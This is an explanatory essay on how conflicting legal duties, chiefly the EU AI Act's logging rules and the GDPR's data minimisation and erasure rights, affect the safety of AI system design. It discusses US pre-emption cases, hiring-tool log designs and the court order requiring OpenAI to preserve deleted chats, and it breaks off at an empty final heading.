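# Conflicting legal obligations and unsafe AI design

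## Overlapping rules, and when they truly conflict

A company that builds or runs an AI system has to obey several bodies of law at once. Product safety law governs how it tests and documents the system, data protection law limits what it may do with information about people, and criminal law forbids it to make or hold certain material. The company must also follow any court orders, regulators' rules for sectors such as medicine and banking, and its contracts with customers. It can usually meet all of these duties together, but sometimes one interferes with another and the company changes the system's design in response. That change can remove something that kept people safe.

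Record-keeping is a simple example. Suppose a job applicant in the EU mentions an illness while answering questions from an automated recruitment tool. The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, will require such a tool to log events automatically and the employer to keep the logs, so that someone can later find out what went wrong. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the applicant a right to have her personal data erased, so the employer seems obliged both to keep the record and to delete it. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, argue that companies cannot remove single entries from such logs without damaging the system's integrity, and so cannot deliver the erasure they owe. That probably overstates the problem, because the right to erasure has exceptions, including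 one for data that another law obliges a company to keep, and the company has some choice over what it logs.

### The two EU laws

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, regulates the processing of personal data in every industry and with any technology. "Processing" covers nearly everything a company can do with data, including storing it. The GDPR binds controllers, who decide why and how to process the data, and processors, who handle data on a controller's behalf. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there. A controller needs a legal basis for each use. AI developers mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own reasons against the rights of the people concerned. Under the principle of data minimisation, they may use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and a separate principle limits how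 long they may store it. Processing special category data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion, is banned, with exceptions.

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, follows the model of product safety law. Like EU rules for toys and lifts, it sets conditions that a system must meet before it goes on sale. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are those for certain listed uses, including hiring, education and credit, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use sufficiently representative data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it records events and a person can oversee it. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter transparency requirements. Separate rules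 cover general-purpose AI models, which can serve many applications. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially and report serious incidents.

Most of these duties fall on the "provider", who develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The "deployer", who uses the system in its work, has fewer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act covers providers anywhere in the world that sell into the EU, and companies abroad whose systems produce output for use there. It also shows that the Act excludes military systems, systems that serve only scientific research, and research and testing before a product reaches the market,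 unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A laboratory may therefore test an unreleased model without any duty under the AI Act, but the GDPR still applies in full to the personal data in its tests.

A company can have a different role under each law. The employer using the recruitment tool is a deployer under the AI Act and normally a controller under the GDPR, and different authorities supervise it in each role.

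Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, data protection law applies to any personal data that a company processes in connection with the Act, and the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two articles. Article 4a permits some use of special category data to test for bias, and Article 59 concerns sandboxes, which are test schemes under a regulator's supervision. A company accused of breaking the GDPR therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to the AI Act in general. The amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), reworded Article 2(7) but kept its substance.

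The AI Act duty does not automatically lapse when it conflicts with the GDPR, because both are EU regulations and neither outranks the other. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, addressed the same issue for the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. It confirmed that the platform law and the GDPR have equal rank, and that authorities must interpret them coherently and compatibly (EDPB, 2026). The same approach ought to hold for the AI Act, so a regulator or court will look hard for a reading under which the company can obey both.

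The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. These are the dates after the July 2026 amendment:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duties on staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
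| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed to tie the start date to their readiness, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text sets fixed dates instead.

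So in December 2026 the GDPR applies, but the high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. A company that trims its logs today is preparing for a duty that begins in a year, and it cannot yet claim that two laws impose conflicting duties on it. Another provision, which may matter more for safety, exempts a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties take effect for it, unless its maker significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives a company some reason to leave an older design alone, even where a change would make it safer.

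### Four kinds of clash

It helps to know first where each duty comes from. A company must obey a statute or court order whether or not it wants to. A contract is also binding, but the company agreed to its terms and can try to renegotiate them. The company can change its own policy at any time. When a company says the law prevents it from keeping records, the actual obstacle may be a promise to its customers.

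A *strict conflict* exists when two binding duties apply and no course of action can satisfy both. For example, if one law required a warning label to carry a certain sentence and another forbade that sentence, the manufacturer would have to break one of them. Strict conflicts are uncommon because legislators usually write exceptions and most duties can be met in more than one way.

Much more often a company faces a *trade-off between duties*, where it can meet both, but meeting one more fully means meeting the other less fully. For example, the AI Act will require a bank that trains a credit-scoring system to use sufficiently representative data, while the GDPR allows the bank to use only as much personal data as the purpose needs. Each extra record from a small group of customers makes the data more representative, but it also adds to the personal information that the bank might lose or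 misuse. The bank has to choose among many datasets that would all be lawful.

*Duplication*, where two regimes require much the same thing in different forms, is more tedious than dangerous, because it adds work but forces no choice. A public body that wants to use a high-risk hiring tool may have to write a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR and a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act, about the same tool and largely the same people. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amended Act now lets the body refer to the first assessment, or copy parts of it, when writing the second. The two remain separate because they have different purposes. Another new provision, Article 2(13), requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where AI Act duties may give way because product-specific law already offers equal or better protection.

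The last kind is *legal uncertainty*, where it is unclear what a rule requires and firms act on their guess about how authorities will enforce it. Suppose the supplier of the hiring tool releases an update that changes how the tool ranks candidates. The supplier must check again that the tool conforms to the AI Act. Graux and colleagues could not settle from either law whether the employer must also redo both of its assessments for a change it did not make and may not understand. Official guidance may help. *A view from Brussels* (2026), from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reported in June that the Commission and the data protection authorities were preparing joint guidelines on the two laws, with a final version possible by the end of the year.

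Outsiders can easily confuse these cases. A company that finds a rule expensive or unclear has an incentive to say that compliance is impossible.

### How courts test for a strict conflict

In disputes over medicines, American courts have had to decide when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so the state duty does not apply in those cases. Lawyers call this impossibility pre-emption.

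The main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder that, in some studies, affects up to 29% of people who take the drug that long. They sued the manufacturers under Minnesota and Louisiana law, which requires manufacturers to warn adequately of dangers they know or should know about. The manufacturers replied that they could not change the warning. A 1984 federal statute allows a generic drug to be sold without new clinical trials, provided its label matches the brand-name drug's.

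The Court considered whether the manufacturers could have complied with both laws. Federal rules let a drug maker strengthen a warning while filing the paperwork, without waiting for approval. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read those rules as letting generic makers do so only to match a new brand-name label or to follow the agency's own instructions. Warning letters to doctors counted as labelling, so they had to match the brand-name label too. The manufacturers could also have asked the FDA to help get the brand-name label changed. The majority assumed that they had a duty to ask, but held that this made no difference, because state law demanded a safer label and asking for one would not have met that demand. The test was whether the company could "independently do under federal law what state law requires of it". A company does not meet that test if it needs special permission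 that an agency may refuse.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the manufacturers had not proved compliance impossible, because they had never asked the regulator for a change. The majority feared that this reasoning would eliminate nearly every conflict, since a company can always ask an agency to reinterpret its rules or Congress to amend a statute. Both sides had a point, and their disagreement matters for AI because a company that says it had no lawful option may not have applied for one.

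Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court had ruled for the patient. Wolfman and Feldman, in *PLIVA v. Mensing and Its Implications*, summarise the ruling as holding that FDA approval of a brand-name label does not generally block a state claim for failure to warn. The maker of a brand-name drug could use the strengthen-first procedure on its own initiative, so it could comply with both laws. In *PLIVA*, oddly, both women lost their claims because pharmacists had filled their prescriptions for the brand-name drug with the generic.

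*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended the reasoning from the label to the drug itself. Karen Bartlett was severely injured by a generic anti-inflammatory and won a claim in New Hampshire that its design was unreasonably dangerous. The manufacturer could not lawfully change the formula, because a generic must have the same active ingredient as the original, and it could not change the label either. A lower court had ruled that the manufacturer could have obeyed both laws by no longer selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because hardly any two laws would conflict if leaving the market counted as compliance.

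The same difficulty arises with AI, since a company can avoid almost any conflict by never launching the product. The term "strict conflict" is only useful if it applies to a company that keeps offering the system. Withdrawing the system is then one way to resolve a conflict, and doesn't prove that none existed.

The doctrine does not apply in Europe, where the AI Act and the GDPR have equal rank and neither cancels the other. It is still useful to ask its central question, which is whether the company could lawfully have done anything by itself to meet both duties. Answering that requires reading the exact words of each rule and checking every exception, as the Court did with the labelling rules.

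### What the European Parliament's study found

At the request of the Parliament's industry committee, Graux and colleagues (October 2025) compared the AI Act with the GDPR and the EU's other digital laws. They sort the problems between the AI Act and the GDPR into overlaps, inconsistencies and gaps. Overlaps are duplicate duties, such as the two impact assessments or the two sets of security records. Inconsistencies are duties that diverge or alter each other's effect, and most of the examples given are trade-offs or uncertainties. Gaps are places where neither law explains how a company should reconcile its duties, which creates legal uncertainty.

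The most telling example from Graux and colleagues is the term "high risk", which appears in both the GDPR and the AI Act. Under the GDPR, risk depends on how likely a particular use of data is to hurt people and how badly, while under the AI Act it depends mainly on whether the system falls into a listed category. Philipp Hacker had already pointed out in a 2024 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, that the same system can be high-risk under one law and not under the other. Graux and colleagues do not regard this as a legal contradiction in the strict sense, since the two laws have different purposes. They warn that fully aligning the laws could weaken the protection that each provides.

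They conclude overall that the main problem between the two laws is "the cumulative weight and misalignment of overlapping frameworks", and they do not report a series of direct contradictions. Supervision adds to the burden because the GDPR has its own system for cross-border cases, while national market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act. One fault in one product could therefore lead to two investigations and two different remedies.

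The study rests on legal analysis and a review of published literature. It shows what the texts require and is good evidence that strict conflicts between them are rare. It did not examine how companies design their systems, so it cannot show whether the accumulated burden makes any system less safe. It also predates the July 2026 amendment, which eased some of the duplication. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), a comparison last updated in October 2026, still finds many overlaps and, in some places, tension and inconsistency.

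Simplifying the rules can remove duplication, but not trade-offs. If the EU merges two forms into one, companies save time and nobody loses protection. But when privacy conflicts with testing or traceability, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and that decision falls to the company's engineers if the legislator does not make it.

### Safety, and the ways out

A *safety-relevant property* is a feature of a system or its operation that helps to prevent, detect, investigate or correct harm. Examples include a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, a log that lets an investigator work out why a system rejected an applicant, and the ability to release a fix quickly.

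"Harm" can be a broad term. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the AI Act, a "serious incident" includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Deleting data can therefore be a safety measure, since nobody can steal data that a company no longer holds, although a shorter log may also make a system less safe in another respect.

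A company that faces a clash can settle it in several ways, and it can combine them:

- It can withhold the product, either everywhere or only in the places where the troublesome rule applies. People there avoid the system's harms and lose its benefits, and they may turn to a worse alternative.
- It can weaken one function, for example by keeping logs for a shorter time or switching off a form of monitoring. This is often cheap, and outsiders may not notice, because a missing record matters only once somebody needs it.
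- Redesign can allow it to meet both duties. A company might store names separately from the technical record, so that it can erase the names and keep the rest.
- It can divide custody of the data. The customer, or an independent body, holds the sensitive part, and the developer sees it only under agreed conditions.
- It can obtain an exemption from a regulator, a court or the legislature. Article 4a of the AI Act, on special category data, is an exemption that the legislature wrote into the law. As *PLIVA* showed, a company cannot count on getting one.
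- Or it can accept the legal risk, carry on as before, and hope that the authorities read the rule its way or never look. The vaguer the rule, the more attractive this becomes.

Only the second of these gives up a safety-relevant property by design, but any of them can do so in practice. A redesign may work badly, and divided custody can slow an investigation. An exemption may come with conditions that make it useless.

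Assessing a particular clash means first tracing each duty to its statute, order, contract or policy, and then identifying what kind of clash it was. The next step is to establish what the company actually did, which may differ from what it announced. The remaining questions are how safety changed and whether the company had a lawful alternative that would have protected people better.

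## Logging for traceability versus data minimisation in the EU

From December 2027, EU legislation will require the makers and users of recruitment tools to keep logs, while the GDPR, also EU legislation, already limits the personal data in them. The legislature has dealt fairly well with how long logs should be kept, but it has left open what they should contain. Their contents matter more for safety, because an investigator cannot recover a detail that the system never recorded.

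### What the two laws require

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. For most systems, the article does not list fields to record or require names or the text of documents. Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, must record specific information: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

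activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out the provider's duty to keep logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's in nearly the same words. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Because the duty covers only logs under each party's control, if the recruitment tool runs on the employer's own servers and sends nothing back to the vendor, the employer must keep the logs and the vendor has none to keep.

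On the other side are three provisions of the GDPR. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, also requires personal data to be "adequate", so a log too thin to serve its purpose fails this test as well. Article 5(1)(e) limits storage time, but only for data in a form that identifies people. The right to erasure in Article 17 applies on certain grounds, for example when the company no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. Its exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member state law, and another exception covers data that the company needs to bring or defend legal claims. (An American court's order, such as the one to preserve ChatGPT logs, would not by itself meet the first of these exceptions.)

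A single law can contain the same tension. *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang, 2025) compares the GDPR with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security rules for connected products in the EU. Both laws require minimisation, traceability and erasure. Under the CRA, a product must record who viewed or changed data, but also let the user permanently remove all data and settings. Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have to balance minimisation against traceability.

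### Each law gives way to the other

Suppose an employer rejects an applicant in January 2028, and in March she asks it to erase all its data about her, including her entries in the recruitment tool's log. The AI Act requires the employer to keep the log for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. Data protection law gives her a right to erasure, but not where another law obliges the employer to keep the data. Read literally, the two rules are circular, because each applies only if the other does not.

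The more convincing reading starts with the GDPR's exception to the right to erasure, which covers data that must be kept under a legal duty. The AI Act imposes such a duty for logs, so the right to erasure does not cover the entries that the employer has to keep. Data protection law has then not "provided otherwise", and the six-month minimum stands. On the opposite reading, any applicant could have her entries deleted on request, and the minimum would mean very little for a hiring tool, since nearly everything such a tool records is about an applicant. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, likewise treats the six months as a statutory minimum that helps a company justify keeping logs for that long, although the company must still consider what the particular data are.

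The legislature singled out data protection law as a reason to depart from the minimum retention period, and those words should have some effect. They probably matter most for data that should never have been in the log. The exception protects a record from erasure only to the extent that the employer needs it to meet its duty. If the tool also saved the applicant's photograph and a remark about her illness, and neither helps anyone monitor the system, the employer should erase them. Other rules may require deletion outright. Under Article 26 itself, police who use biometric identification on recorded footage to find a suspect must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search if the competent authority refuses permission.

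The logging and data minimisation duties therefore do not strictly conflict. An employer can keep a minimal log for six months, decline to erase the entries it needs, and delete them afterwards. Unlike the manufacturers in *PLIVA*, it does not need a regulator's permission to do this. It still faces a trade-off over how much to record, and some legal uncertainty remains until a court or the planned joint guidelines confirm this reading.

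Companies have weaker legal grounds for keeping logs until December 2027, because the exception requires an existing legal obligation and the one in the AI Act does not apply yet. An employer that wants to keep an applicant's log entries today must rely on another ground, such as the need to defend a possible discrimination claim or its legitimate interest in checking the tool. If it relies on legitimate interests, the applicant can object, and the employer must then show compelling reasons to continue. That right to object does not apply to data that a company processes under a legal obligation. For another year, a cautious lawyer therefore has good reason to recommend short logs. On Mahale's reading in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), people's right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since August 2026, sixteen months before anyone has to keep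 the logs that could support an explanation.

### How much detail a log needs

Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which gives engineers little guidance. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. They are voluntary, but once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act.

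The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent the relevant draft standard, *prEN 18229-1*, out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the final version at the end of May 2027, six months before the duties begin for hiring tools. Under the draft, providers must decide for themselves how much traceability a system needs, after evaluating the hazardous situations it could cause. Events to log can include changes in inputs, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. An expected change that fails to happen also counts as an event.

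Under the draft, the retention period depends partly on the kind of harm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. In hiring, this could take much longer than six months. The employer hires someone else, and the rejected applicant may learn only a year later that the tool marked down people from her district. A provider that takes this risk seriously would want to keep logs longer than the six-month statutory minimum. It could argue that a longer period is "appropriate" and therefore legally required, but because the statute specifies only the first six months, it would have to defend its own estimate before a data protection authority.

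Under the draft's narrow definition of traceability for Article 12, an authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was operating in line with the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without enabling anyone to work out why the tool gave a particular applicant 41 points out of 100. It would need to show which version was running, on what kind of job and within what limits, and little of that is personal data. The definition makes it easier to comply with both laws, partly because it requires less than someone investigating an individual complaint would want. A provider may still have to record more, because CEN counts interference with fundamental rights as harm and has separate requirements for events that help people analyse hazardous situations.

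CEN's companion draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), provides the technical groundwork by defining common logging capabilities and an information model for events. Smith, in *AI regulation, standards and reality*, describes the two documents as layers, with the technical specification at the international level and the link to EU regulation at the European level. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, the logging component has no fixed schema. Third parties may see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee to store them securely and delete them once they no longer need them. Without a fixed schema, two vendors of similar hiring tools could both follow the standards and produce very different logs.

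### Erasing one person from a log

Even with the exception for legal obligations, companies will have to erase log entries when the retention period ends or when an entry contains more data than it should. Engineers often build logs to resist such erasure. To prevent tampering, a system may calculate a short code from each entry and the code of the entry before it. Altering or removing an entry later breaks this chain of codes. The draft standard also defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and a log with a missing entry is incomplete. The claim by Graux and colleagues that companies cannot remove single entries therefore has some technical basis.

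Engineers can avoid this conflict if they plan ahead. If the company stores names in a separate table and puts only random numbers in the log, it can meet an erasure request by deleting the applicant's row from the table. This works only if nothing else in the log entry identifies her, and a CV's list of employers and dates usually would. For free text, the company can encrypt each applicant's entries with a separate key and calculate the chain of codes from the encrypted version. When it destroys her key, nobody can read her text, and the chain stays intact. A regulator might still question whether unreadable text counts as erased, particularly if someone could later break the encryption.

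Logging the deletion itself also helps an investigator distinguish a lawful gap from a suspicious one. Ruohonen and colleagues likewise think that, under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product should record erasures and corrections of personal data. These methods are much harder to add to a system that has been writing applicants' names in plain text to several servers and their backups.

### Three possible logs for a hiring tool

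A recruitment tool that screens 10,000 applications a month holds 60,000 records after six months, and the total stays there if the company deletes each record once it is six months old. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with developers and compliance staff at a bank, describes how such a tool typically operates. The software extracts information from each CV, converts it into numbers a computer can compare, scores the match with the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then makes the final decision.

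The fullest log would contain each CV, the instructions that the tool sent to its language model, the model's answer, the score and the recruiter's decision. This is close to the mechanisms for capturing inputs, outputs and metadata that Punzi and colleagues suggest as evidence for Article 12. A pseudonymised log would cover the same events but replace names and contact details with codes, and remove other identifying passages as far as software can find them. A metadata-only log would hold the time, an application number, the model version, the score and the outcome, but nothing that the applicant wrote. The three logs differ in how much a thief could learn from 60,000 stolen records, but all of them contain personal data and fall under the GDPR as long as the employer can link a code or number to a person.

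| Log | Can an investigator reconstruct a decision? | Detect drift? | Identify the human reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Largely, if the company also saved the model version and settings | Yes, and often find the cause | Yes, if each recruiter has a separate login |
| Pseudonymised | Often, but not if a removed detail affected the score | Yes, for groups that the remaining data reveal | Yes, through a separate table of staff codes |
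| Metadata only | No, only the score and outcome | Partly, as a shift in scores or outcomes | Yes, if the log has a field for it |

Pseudonymising the log can make discrimination in hiring harder to trace. Suppose the language model gives otherwise identical CVs a lower score when the name sounds foreign. The log no longer contains the name that caused the low score. An investigator can restore it from the separate table, but only until the company deletes the applicant's row.

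Even the full text may not be enough if the system takes several steps and some of them involve chance. Mahale demonstrates this with an artificial four-step chain. The first and third steps have no influence on the outcome. The second retrieves a value of 0 or 1, the fourth copies that value nine times out of ten, and the outcome is the average of the two. In the run that Mahale examines, the outcome was 1. An investigator looks for the responsible step by rerunning the chain from different points. If the later steps make new random choices, rerunning from the first step lowers the average outcome by 0.5, and so does rerunning from the second, because the second step makes a new choice in both cases. If the investigator can instead replay the later steps with their original random draws, the measured effect of the first step falls to zero and that of the second stays at 0.5.

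That requires a record of the random draws. Even then, the method isn't perfect. In about one run in ten, the decisive step also shows an effect of zero because its direct and indirect effects cancel out. Mahale has not tested the method on a deployed system. But random draws, like model versions and score thresholds, contain no information about an applicant's life, so data minimisation gives a company hardly any reason to leave them out of its logs.

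Detecting drift, a gradual change in how the tool behaves, depends more on numbers than on text. Suppose the tool normally rejects 70 per cent of applicants. One district supplies 2 per cent of them, or 200 a month, and the rejection rate there rises to 75 per cent. A single month of data would not reliably reveal the change, because chance alone typically moves a rate based on 200 people by about three percentage points. Over six months, the district has 1,200 applicants and chance typically moves the rate by only about 1.3 points, so the five-point rise is unlikely to be chance. The retention period therefore directly affects whether anyone notices unfair treatment of small groups.

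A company can reduce the problem by saving monthly totals for each district and deleting the individual records. The totals are harmless if the groups are large enough, but they only allow comparisons planned in advance. Investigating a new suspicion, for example about applicants with gaps in their employment, would require the individual records.

Identifying the human reviewer takes one extra field in the log and is almost unrelated to how much of the CV the log contains. The AI Act requires that field only for remote biometric identification, so a hiring tool can lawfully omit it. In an example from datenschutz notizen, a bank records who reviewed each credit decision and when, which helps show whether staff assess the system's recommendations or simply approve them. In the hiring tool, the same record could show that a recruiter confirmed 300 rejections in an hour. But it would also let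 a manager monitor the recruiter all day, which is a separate data protection problem.

A layered log is probably the best compromise for this tool. The company could keep metadata and reviewer codes for all 60,000 records where the monitoring team can use them. It could encrypt the CV text and give control of it to someone outside that team, who would unlock it for a complaint or an official inquiry. This design costs more than any of the simple ones and depends on that person acting quickly when a complaint comes in.

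### What one start-up did

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied how a start-up's development team dealt with these requirements in practice. Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the start-up, which makes training and support software for industrial workplaces and has about ten people in development and related roles. The study used insider action research, in which a member of an organisation studies a change while helping to bring it about. None of the company's products is high-risk under the AI Act. Preparing for the high-risk rules was company policy, and no statute required the company to keep logs.

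The researchers condensed the relevant articles of the Act into 14 requirements. In a 90-minute session in November 2025, eight staff members compared these requirements with what the company already did, proposed measures and placed each measure on a chart of impact against effort. An outside researcher helped run the session and took notes. The participants answered surveys before and after, and the researchers followed the results for eight weeks.

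Logging was among the more popular requirements, because the engineers already wanted better records for finding faults. Two developers spent about 32 working hours installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that records each call to a language model, including its inputs, outputs, delays and costs, on the company's own cloud servers. They ran into a configuration problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed them only one more day because a customer was waiting for a delivery. When a customer reports an error, the engineers can now trace what happened instead of relying on the customer's description, which was often incomplete.

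The one remaining gap is that the system records which customer organisation used the software but not which person, so it cannot identify who checked a result. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos note that the Act requires this identification for certain high-risk systems. To add it, the company would have to change both its login system and its logging, which could raise privacy concerns.

The study does not show that data protection law made a system less traceable. The requirement covers only remote biometric identification, so the start-up would not need to meet it even if it sold a hiring tool. The researchers mention privacy as a possible difficulty, alongside the engineering work. They do not report that the GDPR led anyone to abandon a plan to identify individual users.

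The staff rated two other requirements, technical documentation and formal risk management, as low in impact and high in effort because they saw both as serving auditors. Developers considered the documentation's value beyond compliance "negligible". After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. This suggests another reason why a log might lack information. Engineers record what helps them fix faults. A reviewer's identity or a year-old entry is mainly useful to an outside investigator, so engineers may never prioritise logging or keeping it, whatever the GDPR requires. This explanation is only a hypothesis to test elsewhere, since the study covers a single small team and one of its authors had a professional stake in the outcome.

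### How record-keeping changes the work

Logging can also change the activity it records. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues use the term *Accountability Capture*, the title of their 2025 paper, for the way organisations rearrange their processes to keep records about an algorithmic system, and for the effects that follow. They surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread, that internal needs and external requirements were in tension, and that some employees resisted the practices imposed on them. They also discuss the consequences for surveillance, privacy and data protection.

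In the hiring example, a recruiter who knows that the log contains her name may read the CVs more carefully. But she may also stick to the tool's ranking because nobody will ask her to explain an ordinary decision, or she may discuss doubtful cases with a colleague by phone, which the tool does not record. The log would then be complete but rather misleading. These effects are plausible guesses, and the survey did not measure them.

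Security and privacy specialists have similar worries about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026. The paper describes a paradox in which the records that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. For example, an agent that gives medical advice must be open to audit because its errors could be catastrophic, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. The paper's suggestions include layered audit trails, role-based access, and different retention rules for routine data and for evidence that a regulator might need.

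They also propose a useful standard for such designs. Developers, regulators, courts and the people affected should each be able to answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing personal information irrelevant to them. The full-text hiring log does not meet this standard if every engineer can open it. The metadata-only log does not meet it either, because a rejected applicant could not use it to find out why the tool rejected her.

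### Does the GDPR make companies log too little?

There is good evidence that the duties to log and to minimise data are in tension, but very little that companies have made their systems less safe as a result. Graux and colleagues analysed legal texts, the Valencia workshop collected expert opinion, and Chappidi and colleagues asked practitioners about their experience. The start-up is the only case here that shows a log in detail, and privacy was at most one of several possible obstacles there. None of these works compares the logs of companies inside and outside the GDPR's reach, or describes a harmful decision that investigators could not explain because a company had left something out of its logs to comply with the GDPR.

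The idea that the GDPR leads to poor logs is a conjecture, though a reasonable one. A data protection authority can already fine a company for storing too much about applicants, but no authority can yet fine it under Article 12 of the AI Act for recording too little. Excess data is also easier to discover because a leak can expose it, while nobody notices a missing entry until they look for it. But storage costs, deadlines and a lack of interest could produce equally thin logs, and debugging tools that save full inputs may lead companies to keep more than they should. Comparing the log settings that one vendor ships to customers in the EU and elsewhere, and asking its engineers to explain any difference, would be a good first step in separating these explanations.

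## A court order to keep chats that users had deleted

In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to keep conversations that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The EU's rules on logs and on personal data make some allowance for each other, but the American order made none for European law. OpenAI had been deleting chats to comply with privacy statutes, contracts with business customers and its own policy for consumers.

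The order arose from a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023. Other news organisations later sued too (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The publishers object to the use of millions of their articles to build AI systems. OpenAI replies that US law permits this as "fair use", a doctrine that allows some copying without a licence. The publishers also claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe their copyright, and the logs of those answers are the obvious evidence to check.

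### From a refusal to an order

In January 2025, the newspapers complained about the deletions to Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case. She refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but she asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and asked for a legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI's lawyers mentioned users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world.

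The newspapers tried again in May. OpenAI had still not said whether it would set the data aside voluntarily, so Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion.

OpenAI (2025) asked her in a letter the next day to reconsider. It argued that it already held tens of billions of conversations, far more than any expert could read, so both sides would have to work from a sample, and the newspapers had not shown that such a sample would be unrepresentative. OpenAI denied deleting anything because of the lawsuit and said it had explained its retention rules to the Times's lawyers in February 2024. It added that a user could no longer erase a chat about a relative's health or immigration status. The public version of the letter refers to "legal, contractual, regulatory,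 and ethical commitments" but doesn't name any privacy statute.

Wang's answer, in her *Order* of 16 May (Wang, 2025), depended on a point about sampling. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who gets round the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes his chats. If many people did this, copying would be rarer in the remaining chats than in the full set. For example, if 1,000 out of a million chats reproduced a news article, and users deleted half of those but only a tenth of the others, the rate among the surviving chats would be about 56 in 100,000 instead of 100. A larger sample of the surviving chats would not correct the error.

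Wang did not find that users had behaved this way. She left open whether the deleted chats were relevant and whether keeping them was proportionate, and she invited the parties to suggest limits or a way to test whether deleted chats differed from the rest. Her caution is understandable, since a court can lift the order later but cannot recover deleted data. At a hearing on 27 May, she stressed that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

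District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That inference is enough to justify preserving evidence, but it is much weaker than proof that users deleted chats for that reason.

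### What OpenAI kept

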